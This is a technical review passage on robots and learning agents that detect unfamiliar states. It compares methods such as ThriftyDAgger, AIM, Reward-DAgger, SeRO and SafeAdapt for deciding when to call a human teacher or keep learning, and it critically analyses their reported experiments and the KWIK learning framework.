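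Laskey explains that confidence comes from a classifier trained on old data. Once the car is driving itself, its own small errors take it into states the demonstrations never covered, where the classifier's confidence is a poor guide. This supports having a separate check for unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show that Chernova and Veloso's distance rule is the right one, since Laskey did not include that rule in the comparison. Laskey notes that under this rule, a few stray demonstrations that lie close together, far from all the others, can make an unusual region look familiar. Later robot methods use other measures of novelty.

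The comparison counted only missed detections, so a detector that flagged every state would have scored perfectly. Laskey did not report false alarms for this test.

### Leaving the rule on after training

The highway agent did all its learning before release. Most states it found unfamiliar were ones the teacher had not yet demonstrated. The test road had a new pattern of traffic, but the cars followed the same rules as in training. Chernova and Veloso never closed a lane, sped up the other cars or otherwise changed the highway after the agent had finished learning. Their result therefore shows that requests can make initial training safer, but it does not show that a deployed agent makes fewer errors if it goes back to learning when its surroundings change.

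Chernova and Veloso propose leaving the checks on after training. An agent that kept comparing its state with its demonstrations could alert the user to system faults and unexpected input, and the comparison takes very little computation at each step. They did not test the idea and say it needs further study.

A deployed car would also need a different fallback, because the method assumes that the agent can pause whenever it is unsure. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 27 metres each second it waits for the teacher to answer.

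## Robot arms that call a human in new or risky states

A robot arm at a workbench can usually stop and wait without danger, unlike a car at highway speed. *ThriftyDAgger* describes a way for such a robot to call a human, hand over control and learn from what the human does. Like Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy, it uses two separate triggers. The robot calls if the state is new to it or if the robot is likely to fail. The experiments include runs with each trigger removed, so they give more evidence than the highway experiment about what a check for unfamiliar conditions adds.

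### Scoring novelty and risk

The robot's policy consists of five neural networks. Each one learns from a different random sample of the human's demonstrations, and all five propose an action at every step. The novelty score measures how much the proposals disagree:

$$\text{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}_k\left[\pi_k(s)_j\right]$$

An action has $d$ parts, such as sideways movement and rotation, and $\pi_k(s)_j$ is part $j$ of the action that network $k$ proposes in state $s$. If all five networks propose moving the gripper 2 cm to the left, the variance for that part is zero. If they propose −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 cm, the variance is 2. Strong disagreement suggests that the networks had few similar examples to copy.

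For the risk score, another network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes its proposed action and carries on alone. Risk is one minus this estimate:

$$\text{Risk}(s, a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

A familiar state can still be risky. For example, a robot threading a ring over a peg may have jammed the ring against the side many times and still not know how to free it. However, the risk network has learned from a limited set of states, and its estimates are unreliable in states far from those. The robot therefore calls a human if either the novelty score or the risk score exceeds its threshold.

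### A budget for calls

The user sets both thresholds by choosing a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may call. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the corresponding score over the states the robot has already visited. The user doesn't have to tune the thresholds by hand, but they are relative to the robot's own past scores. About 1% of its steps will still exceed each threshold even after it has become very good at its task.

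The robot must meet stricter conditions to take back control. Its proposed action must differ from the human's by less than average, and the risk must be below the median for the states it has visited. So the robot calls the human in the riskiest 1% of states but resumes control only in the safer half, a wide hysteresis band.

After each attempt at the task, the robot retrains its policy on all the human's actions so far and recalculates the thresholds. It uses its own actions to estimate risk but not to train the policy, so that it doesn't learn to copy its own mistakes.

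### What the calls cost the human

The burden on the human is

$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the expected number of calls per attempt, $L$ is the delay in switching to the human and back, counted in actions, and $I$ is the average number of actions the human takes per call. The budget limits only the number of calls. Because the robot is slow to take control back, each call can involve a lot of work.

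In the main experiment, ThriftyDAgger called the human 84 times during training, and the human took 4,153 of the 10,000 steps, or about 49 actions per call. SafeDAgger made 334 calls but needed only 1,540 human actions. If each switch takes as long as $L$ actions, the total burdens are $84L + 4{,}153$ and $334L + 1{,}540$, which are equal when $L$ is about 10. ThriftyDAgger is easier on the human only if switching takes longer than that, which is likely for someone who has to leave other work to help and unlikely for someone already at the controls.

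### Threading a ring over a peg

In this experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring from a random position and thread it over a fixed peg. Each method that used calls or takeovers began with the same 30 demonstrations (2,687 actions) and then had 10,000 steps of training shared between the human and the robot. In one of these methods, HG-DAgger, the robot never calls the human, who watches throughout and decides when to take over. A policy that only imitated recorded demonstrations was given 45 instead of 30.

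The researchers then tested each policy alone in 100 attempts, and again in 20 attempts with human help allowed. The table's figures for human actions and human share are calculated from the totals in *ThriftyDAgger*.

| Method | Extra human actions in training | Success alone | Success with help | Human share of actions with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1,317 | 24 of 100 | not tested | not tested |
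| SafeDAgger | 1,540 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 18% |
| LazyDAgger | 996 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 11% |
| HG-DAgger | 1,705 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 4,153 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 2,555 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 6% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 936 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 10% |

SafeDAgger shows why success rates with and without human help have to be kept separate. It succeeded in 85% of attempts with help, but alone it did no better than the policy that only imitated demonstrations, so the human accounted for nearly all of the difference. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise warns that a newer robot's success can rise simply because it delegates more actions to an expert.

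Working alone, ThriftyDAgger's robot failed in 27 of 100 attempts, compared with 76 for a robot trained only by imitation. But it also had more than three times as many extra human actions to learn from, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the timing of the calls.

### Removing the novelty trigger

*ThriftyDAgger* includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. Without the novelty trigger, the robot's success rate when acting alone fell from 73% to 49%. The drop is too large to be explained by which 100 ring positions were tested, but the paper gives only one result per version, and another training run might have come out differently. The more serious problem is that the version without the trigger also had about 1,600 fewer human actions to learn from, which may explain some or all of the drop.

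Of the two reduced versions, the robot that called only in novel states reached 49% after 936 human actions, while the one that called only in risky states needed 2,555 to get equally far. Imitation alone stayed at 24% with 1,317 extra actions. Lessons in novel states therefore seem to have taught the robot more per human action than either lessons in risky states or additional complete demonstrations.

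The tests with human help support the same conclusion. Both reduced versions succeeded about half the time alone, or roughly 10 times in 20 attempts. Calls triggered by novelty raised this to 18, while calls triggered by risk raised it only to 12. Novelty seems to have been the better warning of failure on this task, though 20 attempts give a rough estimate at best.

On a harder task, stacking one cube on another when both start in random positions, the contrast was larger:

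| Method | Extra human actions in training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1,855 | 5 of 100 |
| SafeDAgger | 2,710 | 3 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 2,858 | 56 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 4,196 | 52 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 1,922 | 8 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 841 | 31 of 100 |

The risk-only and imitation-only robots had almost the same amount of extra teaching and did almost equally badly. The novelty-only robot did far better with less than half as much teaching.

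This is the paper's best evidence that unfamiliar states are a useful time to teach the robot, but takeovers could be valuable even at random moments. Complete demonstrations leave out positions that experts never reach, as Costa's virtual hand showed, while a takeover starts in a state the robot itself reached. SafeDAgger's result is some evidence against that explanation, since its lessons also began in the robot's own states and taught it almost nothing about stacking cubes. But its calls lasted fewer than five actions on average, which may be too short to demonstrate a recovery.

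### A cable, and three robots at once

The researchers also tested ThriftyDAgger on a physical surgical robot, which used small camera images to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. A policy that only imitated 25 demonstrations failed in all 15 attempts. After 347 further human actions, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts. The robot trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 of 15 after 301 further human actions. Fifteen attempts are too few to rank these two methods, and the imitation-only policy had no extra data, so the experiment mainly shows that a robot can learn this task from human takeovers.

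When a human could help, both robots succeeded in all 15 attempts. With ThriftyDAgger, the human took 23 of the 942 actions. This was enough because the policy had already learned most of the task.

In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots that were threading rings, and played a card-matching game when no robot was calling them. The results below are averages for one session of 350 time steps.

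| Method | Calls or takeovers | Human actions | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no card game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger gave the best results for both people and robots. Participants found SafeDAgger frustrating because it kept interrupting them, often in very similar states. Even with ThriftyDAgger, they spent about half of the session controlling a robot. The ring count combines the work of robots and humans, and the study did not test the robots alone afterwards. The results therefore show that well-timed calls make better use of a person's attention, but not that the robots learned.

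### When the networks agree on the wrong action

Disagreement between networks is an imperfect sign of trouble. The networks may all make the same mistake, because they learned from overlapping demonstrations, or they may disagree about something that doesn't matter. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with a single network that chose between four ways to push a block. The network counted as uncertain when it spread its probability over several pushes. But a human teacher may pick any of several equally good pushes, so high uncertainty does not always mean that the robot needs help.

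Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, found that an earlier method, which relies on disagreement alone, both missed risky situations and raised false alarms in a driving simulator. In one drive, the car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert would have taken over, but the disagreement score stayed below its threshold. In another, the score triggered a call at a curve that a more experienced agent could handle. ThriftyDAgger's risk score might have caught the first case. But on a simple test road with traffic cones and one roadblock, ThriftyDAgger also called for help on clear, straight stretches.

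Their alternative, AIM, learns to predict when the expert would step in. The expert first watches two drives and takes over where necessary. A network then learns to assign −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to the actions the agent would have taken in the same states, if they differ enough from the expert's. It also passes these values back to earlier states, so the agent can call the expert before it reaches danger. The agent calls when the value of its proposed action is in the top 5% for the states it has driven through.

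Cai and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 steps of expert control for each method in which the agent decides when to call the expert. They then tested the trained policies on new roads without the expert. AIM reached its destination in 82% of drives, ThriftyDAgger in 58%, and plain imitation of 2,000 expert steps in 33%. The expert reached it in 84%.

They describe the advantage over ThriftyDAgger as a 40% improvement in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency". The figure fits the success rates, since 82 is 41% more than 58, but it doesn't fit the amount of help on the driving task. There, AIM learned more from a similar amount of help, using about 1,900 expert steps to ThriftyDAgger's 2,000, with the expert in control for 24% of its training compared with 21%. It needed much less help only on a second task, finding a way through a grid of rooms with doors. On that task it succeeded in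 63% of attempts after about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 42% after 2,000.

AIM's advantage seems to come from looking ahead, which its network does by passing values back to earlier states. When Cai and colleagues prevented this, success on the driving task dropped to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's.

The expert in these experiments was another neural network, not a person, so it never tired or answered late. The reported success rates also come from the best version of the policy saved during each of five training runs, which probably overstates how well every method performs.

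The results also don't show that a robot can do without a novelty check. AIM's predictions, like ThriftyDAgger's risk estimates, come from a network trained on particular states, so they may be wrong in others. The tests on new roads measured how well the agent drove alone, but not whether it would have called a human at the right moments.

### Calling when progress stalls

Another approach ignores both novelty and the policy's own uncertainty, and asks whether the task is getting done. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a large pretrained model that watches the camera images, reads the instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls a human in either of two cases:

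- Progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 steps and is at least 0.05 below its peak in that period, as when the robot drops an object.
- Progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 steps, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

The human then finishes the attempt, and the robot later retrains on the human's actions. Because the progress estimate doesn't depend on the policy, the same settings still work after the policy changes. ThriftyDAgger, by contrast, has to update its networks and thresholds as the robot learns.

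Li and colleagues first tested how well the calls matched failures on four simulated household tasks. They scored each method by averaging the share of failed attempts in which it called a human and the share of successful attempts in which it didn't. At its best settings, Reward-DAgger scored at least 96% on every task, higher than ThriftyDAgger and four other detectors. Some of the others could call earlier, but with more errors.

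They then compared three methods on a physical arm. One, Diff-DAgger, adds noise to the policy's proposed action and calls a human if the policy removes that noise poorly. All three started from the same pretrained policy and went through two rounds of retraining, with a fixed amount of human teaching in each round. The table shows each method's success without help over 20 attempts per task.

| Task | Before retraining | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
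|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| All four (80 attempts) | 39 | 51 | 42 | 44 |

Reward-DAgger's robot failed 29 times after retraining, compared with 41 before, so it appears to do better on its own. The method's lead over the other two was seven to nine successes in 80 attempts, which could easily be chance. In simulation, with three training runs per method, Reward-DAgger finished first on two of the four tasks and close to the best on the others.

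Li and colleagues also report a "return on human effort", the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of attempts in which a human steps in. A robot that called a faultless human in every attempt would score 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, even if it could do nothing by itself. After the second round of retraining, ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.42 and 0.56 on the four physical tasks, and Reward-DAgger between 0.59 and 0.77. ThriftyDAgger's lower scores fit their observation that it often called during attempts that were going well. In these tests, a person judged whether a rescue would still have been possible when the robot called, but nobody carried out the rescue.

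The weakness of this approach is that the robot calls a human only after it runs into trouble, much like Costa and Botelho's apprentice. A robot that keeps missing its grasp may keep trying for several seconds before it calls, and the check for stalled progress can't work during the first 225 steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less suitable where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

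### Comparisons with lessons at random times

None of the three main methods was compared with training on the same number of human actions collected at random moments. *Fleet-DAgger* comes closer to that comparison. Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots sharing ten supervisors, which were trained programs, and compared their method with assigning supervisors at random for about the same total time. Their method completed more tasks in all three simulated settings. But it also sent supervisors to reset robots that had fallen over or dropped something, whereas random assignment could leave such robots stuck. The count of completed tasks also includes those done with a supervisor's help. The result is therefore weak evidence that training in unfamiliar states produces a better policy.

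A Munich team has more directly compared lessons chosen where the robot is uncertain with lessons chosen at random. idw's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a notice on a German science news service, describes a robot that stops when it is unsure, waits for a person to show it what to do, and needs up to 20% less training as a result. The closest experiment is in an earlier paper by members of the team, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a robot's policy, measured how much they disagreed at the start of a task, and requested demonstrations mainly for tasks and starting positions where disagreement was high.

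Choosing demonstrations by disagreement raised one large policy's success on simulated household tasks to 53%, compared with 45% for the same number of demonstrations chosen at random. With another large policy, success was 75%, compared with 65%. On a physical arm, 150 demonstrations chosen by disagreement led to 47% success, including partial credit, while the best alternative reached 39%. In all of these tests, the researchers chose the demonstrations before the robot started work. The results therefore support choosing demonstrations by uncertainty, but they don't test whether a robot should interrupt a task to learn.

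Römer and colleagues also separated two parts of the benefit. Using disagreement to choose which task to teach, instead of choosing at random, added 11.1 percentage points, while choosing the starting position within the task added only 3.4.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated the simulated comparison and found that a request could return a demonstration the policy already had. After 75 requests, the policy taught by disagreement succeeded in 61.9% of attempts and the policy taught at random in 54.7%. Random choice produced only 46 new demonstrations on average, compared with 69 for disagreement, so this difference may explain some of the seven-point gap. Keller and colleagues kept the original selection rule, so the Munich simulations probably had the same problem. It should not affect the physical arm, where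 a person gives a new demonstration each time.

They also tested whether a robot can use its uncertainty to decide when to hand over control. The robot handed the starting situations it was most uncertain about to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. They scored its choices of which situations to hand over on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is the best possible choice in hindsight. Across ten tasks, the better uncertainty measures scored about 0.5, but counting how many demonstrations of each task the policy had seen scored 0.52. Within a single task, after ten rounds of training, the best measure scored only 0.11.

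The measures mostly identified tasks the robot had not been taught, but were little help in predicting which attempts at a familiar task would fail. This is partly because 44% of the variation in outcomes arose between repeated attempts from the same starting situation, which no score taken at the start can predict. ThriftyDAgger scores every step, so it could detect problems that develop later, such as a ring jamming halfway down the peg.

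## Agents that recover without a teacher

The robots in the previous section needed a person to show them what to do. A walking robot that tips over where nobody can reach it has to learn to get up by trial and error. Its usual reward, for moving forward quickly, gives it little guidance. *SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) instead rewards the robot for getting closer to states it knows.

### Turning unfamiliarity into a reward

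Kim and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Part of the policy network processes the same sensor readings several times, each time with a different random set of its units switched off. The outputs tend to vary more in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. The robot divides the variance of each output by the largest variance recorded for it in training, which gives a ratio $r_i$ between 0 and 1. It then combines the ratios into a single score, the uncertainty distance:

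$$d = \frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

$d$ is an average that gives larger ratios more weight, so a confident output can't cancel out a very uncertain one. For ratios of 0.9 and 0.1, $d$ is 0.82, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

In an unfamiliar state, the robot's reward is a constant times $-d$, where $d$ is measured at the state it reaches next. If rolling partway over lowers $d$ from 0.9 to 0.7, the reward rises, so the robot can learn from partial progress before it has ever stood up. Once it is back in a familiar state, it receives the ordinary task reward.

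A frozen copy of the original policy computes the score throughout. If that network kept learning while the robot lay on its back, it would probably start to score that position as familiar, and the reward would rise without the robot turning over.

Learning to get up could also overwrite the robot's ability to walk. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues add a penalty:

$$(1-d)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{org}})$$

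Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the original policy's. The penalty is strong in familiar states, where $d$ is small, so the robot keeps its old behaviour. It becomes weak in very unfamiliar states, where $d$ is close to 1, so the robot can try new actions.

The method assumes that the old skill will work again once the robot is back in a familiar state. That is reasonable for an undamaged robot lying on its back, but a robot with a broken leg may have no familiar state to return to, and has to learn a new way of walking.

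### Learning to get up

Kim and colleagues tested four simulated robots, each trained for a million steps to move forward. Training episodes ended as soon as a robot fell or flipped over, so none of them had learned to recover. The researchers then started the robots upside down or lying on the floor. The table shows the average total reward per episode before any retraining.

| Robot | Normal start | Fallen start |
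|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 11,896 | −635 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,411 | 758 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,070 | 576 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,555 | 1 |

The experiments compared SeRO with two ways of retraining the robots using the standard algorithm it builds on. In the first, the robot kept receiving the ordinary task reward while it was down. This failed for all four robots. The ant, for example, learned to move without turning over. In the second, the robot received no reward until it was back in a familiar state, so it first had to get up by chance. The half-cheetah never managed this, whereas with SeRO it learned to turn over in all five runs. SeRO also brought all four robots back to roughly their original performance, which the second method did not.

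Nobody acted for the robots, and they did not improve by acting less, so the recovery came from learning.

In these runs the experimenters told the robot which states were familiar. It did about as well when it had to decide by comparing $d$ with a threshold. But the retraining episodes still began with the robot on the floor, so this test gives little evidence of how often a robot would mistake a familiar state for an unfamiliar one while walking normally.

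### Mistakes along the way

Kim and colleagues did not count the robots' mistakes while learning. They scored retraining only by the reward earned in familiar states, so a robot that lies still gets the same score as one that keeps slamming itself against the floor. Even when the half-cheetah recovers successfully, it shakes its legs, hits the floor and tumbles over. A physical robot might damage itself or hurt someone before it learned to recover. The attempt may still be worthwhile if the alternative is to lie there until someone comes, but the experiment can't show whether the robot makes fewer errors overall.

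Domberg and Schildbach give an idea of how long a physical robot might take to recover. They moved a policy trained in simulation onto a model car, which drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving steadied after about eight minutes of learning, but the car needed around 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes at 20 steps a second, to earn as much reward as in simulation. They then put socks on the rear wheels to make them slip. The car sometimes spun out in corners until it learned to drive slightly slower, which reduced its reward somewhat. Domberg and Schildbach describe the crashes and spins but don't report how many there were.

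A robot also has to act in the first few seconds, before it has learned anything about the new conditions. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses unfamiliarity to choose actions without retraining the policy. When a simulated car's camera shows something unfamiliar, the system tries different combinations of steering, throttle and brake over 30 steps, and favours those that slow the rise in unfamiliarity. In runs at 20 km/h, the car avoided new obstacles 71% of the time, compared with 24% when it acted at random. When it only followed the road, it crashed in every run.

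They did not compare this with braking alone. The system detected obstacles from about 8 metres away on average, and a car braking hard from 20 km/h on a dry road needs only about 3 metres to stop, so a rule to brake might have done better. Because the policy stays the same, the car is no better prepared the next time it meets the same obstacle.

### Switching to a stored policy

If developers can foresee some of the changes an agent will meet, they can store a policy for each. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) tested this with an agent that defends a simulated network of 13 machines. The agent and an attacker each take one action per step. The agent can, for example, set up a decoy, remove malicious software or restore a machine to an earlier safe state. One attacker, Meander, takes over each part of the network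 before moving to the next. Another, B_line, already knows the network and heads straight for its most important server.

The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker. The detector raises an alarm when the network enters a state that never followed the same previous state and action in the recordings. False alarms were rare as long as the attacker kept to its strategy. They occurred in 15 of 1,000 episodes with Meander and 1 of 1,000 with B_line. But the false alarm rate was very sensitive to the detector's threshold. When the researchers also flagged transitions with a probability below 1 in 100,000, all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the B_line episodes contained an alarm.

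In the main test, the attacker changed from Meander to B_line partway through. The detector flagged the change one step later. The agent restored the affected machine to a safe state, then switched to its stored policy for B_line on the next step. Each episode then contained zero to two unfamiliar transitions.

When Samaddar and colleagues removed the restoring step, the alarms continued even though the agent still switched to the right policy, because the network had moved into states that were new to that policy. Like SeRO's robot, which has to get up before it can walk, the agent had to return to familiar states before its existing skill was useful.

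To simulate an unknown attacker, Samaddar and colleagues deleted the policy and the recordings for B_line, along with the agent's ability to change policies. The detector still flagged the change promptly, but the number of unfamiliar transitions per episode stayed high. The agent could restore a machine, but the attacker kept using the same strategy and the agent had learned no better response. Without learning, this kind of fallback can fully handle only changes that someone has prepared for. In other cases it provides extra time, which helps only if an expert or a learning process uses it. The researchers want experts to take over in such cases, and they leave learning during operation to future work.

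The contrast between known and unknown attackers comes partly from the measure, which counted unfamiliar transitions, not successful attacks. Deleting the recordings of B_line made that attacker's usual moves unfamiliar by definition, so the count could have been high even if the agent had defended the network well.

### The case for never stopping

An agent that learned all the time would not need a switch to start learning. *Position*, the essay in favour of such agents, limits its case to settings where the agent still receives a trustworthy reward after release. It argues that such an agent's situation never stops changing, because the agent's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people revise its goals, and new situations arise. A fixed policy gets worse until someone retrains it, while an agent that keeps learning can use the reward to adapt.

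The essay illustrates this with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. One agent keeps learning how to swing the pendulum upright over 250,000 steps. Copies of its policy, frozen every 30,000 steps, eventually fail because they haven't learned to push hard enough against the rust. Without rust, the later copies do as well as the agent that keeps learning. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that after a sudden change to their sensors, simulated agents could not move with learning switched off, while some of those that updated at every step recovered almost completely.

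Both experiments compare constant learning with no learning, and neither includes an agent that starts learning when a detector fires. Slow rust might be hard for such an agent to handle. If conditions change slowly enough, the running average in Domberg and Schildbach's detector may change with them, and the detector may never fire.

*Position* also cites commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, learns from their reactions and updates its policy every hour and a half to two hours. The updated tool made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the tool learned to make fewer unwanted suggestions without losing useful ones. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers raised revenue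 by over $30 million a year. In both cases a mistake does little harm, since the user only ignores a suggestion or waits longer for a car.

*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* accepts that retraining can count as continual learning if the agent itself decides when to start, as Domberg and Schildbach's robots do. The essay is therefore less opposed to switching than its title suggests. The remaining disagreement is whether an agent should keep learning when nothing seems wrong.

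### Learning when nothing is wrong

One objection is that learning by trial and error causes mistakes of its own. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested simulated robots that learn at every step and have no detector. After 500,000 steps in normal conditions, the researchers suddenly changed the conditions and let the robots learn for another 1.5 million steps. Every 10,000 steps, they paused the learning and tested the policy on 50 attempts. The table gives the results for the version that recovered best on four of the five tasks.

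| Change | Success before adapting | Best test while learning | Average test while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, stuck leg | 0% | 86% | 54% |
| Four-legged robot, goal moved | 0% | 85% | 44% |
| Four-legged robot, slippery floor | 0% | 68% | 28% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube, goal moved | 0% | 78% | 23% |
| Humanoid carrying a box, damaged joints | 8% | 25% | 12% |

The robots' best test results show that they can recover, often from complete failure, but they still failed some tests as they improved. On the slippery floor, for example, the policy failed in 72% of test attempts over the whole period. The test results exclude falls and collisions during the learning itself.

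The robot arm's results support having a rule for when to stop learning. Every version of the method learned to push the cube to the new goal, then got worse as it kept learning, and settled at around 20% success. An arm that had stopped learning near its peak could have kept most of its gains.

Constant learning can make an agent worse even when conditions haven't changed. Some of the four-legged robots got worse during the first 500,000 steps, in the conditions they had trained for. With the settings that had worked for walking, the policies for the arm and the humanoid tended to break down during this period, and the researchers had to retune them extensively. A detector that switched learning on only in unfamiliar conditions would avoid this risk, except when it raised a false alarm.

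Constant change also makes a policy harder to verify. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes methods for proving that a trained policy has certain properties before release. Such a proof applies only to the policy that engineers checked, so an update can invalidate it. If an agent updates 20 times a second, engineers have no obvious point at which to check it again.

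Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) show in *SafeAdapt* that retraining can make an agent unsafe in conditions it used to handle safely. They trained agents to cross a small grid representing a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained them on a grid with holes in different places. All the agents learned to cross the new grid, but their share of safe trips across the old one fell from 100% to 10%. They still chose a safe action in 88% of the old grid's dangerous positions, but a single wrong choice on the route is enough to fall in. A penalty for changing important parts of the network, broadly similar to SeRO's, raised the share of safe trips on the old grid only to 60%.

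Their own method kept it at 100%. Before retraining, it calculates a range for each of the network's parameters, such that every policy with all its parameters in range is provably safe on the old grid. If an update takes a parameter outside its range, the method moves it back to the edge. To see how a proof can cover so many policies, suppose a position has $m$ safe actions and the network gives them a combined probability above $m/(m+1)$. At least one safe action then has a probability above $1/(m+1)$, while all the unsafe ones together have less than that, so the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions, the combined probability has to exceed 75%.

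The method needs a rule that identifies the unsafe actions in every dangerous position. Such a rule is easy to write for a small grid but much harder for a busy street. The guarantee also covers only the old conditions, so the agent can still make mistakes while it learns to handle new ones.

*Position* replies that fixed policies are not safe either, because they degrade as the world changes. This is a fair objection to never retraining, but not to retraining only when something has changed. The essay also advises developers to monitor a learning agent and keep a fallback policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly. Such an agent would still need a detector and a threshold, though they would be used to stop the learner instead of starting it.

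### Constant learning with and without a detector

The most direct test would give two copies of a robot the same damage, let one learn at every step and the other only after an alarm, and count the errors of both. None of the experiments above did this. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with a drone that constantly updates a model of how it moves. When a detector finds signs that conditions have changed, the drone gives less weight to old data, but the detector doesn't start the learning.

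Suppose one of the model's estimates rests on 100 equally informative measurements. After an alarm, the drone multiplies their weight by $\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the 100 old measurements count as 25, so the next 25 make up half of the evidence, rather than the fifth they would make up without the alarm.

Yadav and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole, changing the masses and pushing the cart. The prediction error was 24.0 with no learning during operation, 10.3 with constant learning alone and 5.8 with both constant learning and the detector. Constant learning accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. They then flew a real drone that dropped a hanging load in mid-flight. Across nine combinations of load and speed, the detector reduced the drone's average distance from its planned path by 11% to 18%.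 With the heaviest load at the highest speed, the distance fell from 13.5 to 12.0 cm.

Both versions flew the same route without human help, so the detector's benefit came from better learning. But the drone learns by comparing its predicted and actual movement, which it can do without crashing, so the result may not apply to robots that learn from reward by trial and error.

Other studies suggest that a detector can save effort even where it doesn't improve accuracy. *When to Adapt* (2026) tested software that labels the parts of a robot's camera images. Adapting the software only after a detected change worked about as well as adapting it on every frame, with far fewer adaptations. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) proposes the same kind of trigger for software that predicts weld quality, to avoid paying for quality labels that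 add nothing.

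## What can be proved about stopping to learn

The experiments so far cover particular robots and tasks, often with only a few training runs each. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including the worst one. It can show whether an agent could in principle stop to learn only a limited number of times, make almost no mistakes and eventually work alone, though not whether a real agent meets the assumptions.

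### Learning without guessing

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a learner that is not allowed to guess. For each input in a series, it must either predict the output or return "I don't know", after which it receives the correct output. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than a set margin. The learner may fail in only a small share of runs, and there must be a fixed limit on how often it returns "I don't know".

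Without that limit, the learner could avoid all mistakes by never making a prediction. If the limit is seven, the learner has to get all its other answers right by itself, however long the run lasts.

The simplest limit applies to a learner with a finite list of candidate rules. The list has to include the true rule, and the outputs the learner receives must be free of errors. For each input, the learner does the following:

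1. It applies every remaining candidate to the input.
2. If they all give the same output, it returns that output.
3. If they disagree, it returns "I don't know", receives the correct output and deletes every candidate that predicted something else.

The learner never deletes the true rule, because that rule always predicts the correct output. So when all the remaining candidates make the same prediction, that prediction is correct. When their predictions differ, the learner returns "I don't know" and deletes at least one wrong candidate. It can delete at most $N-1$ of the $N$ candidates, so it returns "I don't know" at most $N-1$ times.

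Suppose a robot loads boxes onto a shelf that can hold some whole number of kilograms from 1 to 8, and the robot doesn't know which. It has eight candidates, so it will ask at most seven times. The first box weighs 5 kg, which is too heavy under the limits from 1 to 4 but not under those from 5 to 8. The robot asks, learns that the shelf will hold, and deletes four candidates. If the true limit is 6 kg, asking about a 7 kg box and then a 6 kg box leaves only the correct candidate, for three questions in all. The robot needs all seven questions if the true limit is 8 kg and the boxes arrive from lightest to heaviest, because each box from 2 kg to 8 kg then eliminates only one candidate. The robot doesn't overload the shelf in either case.

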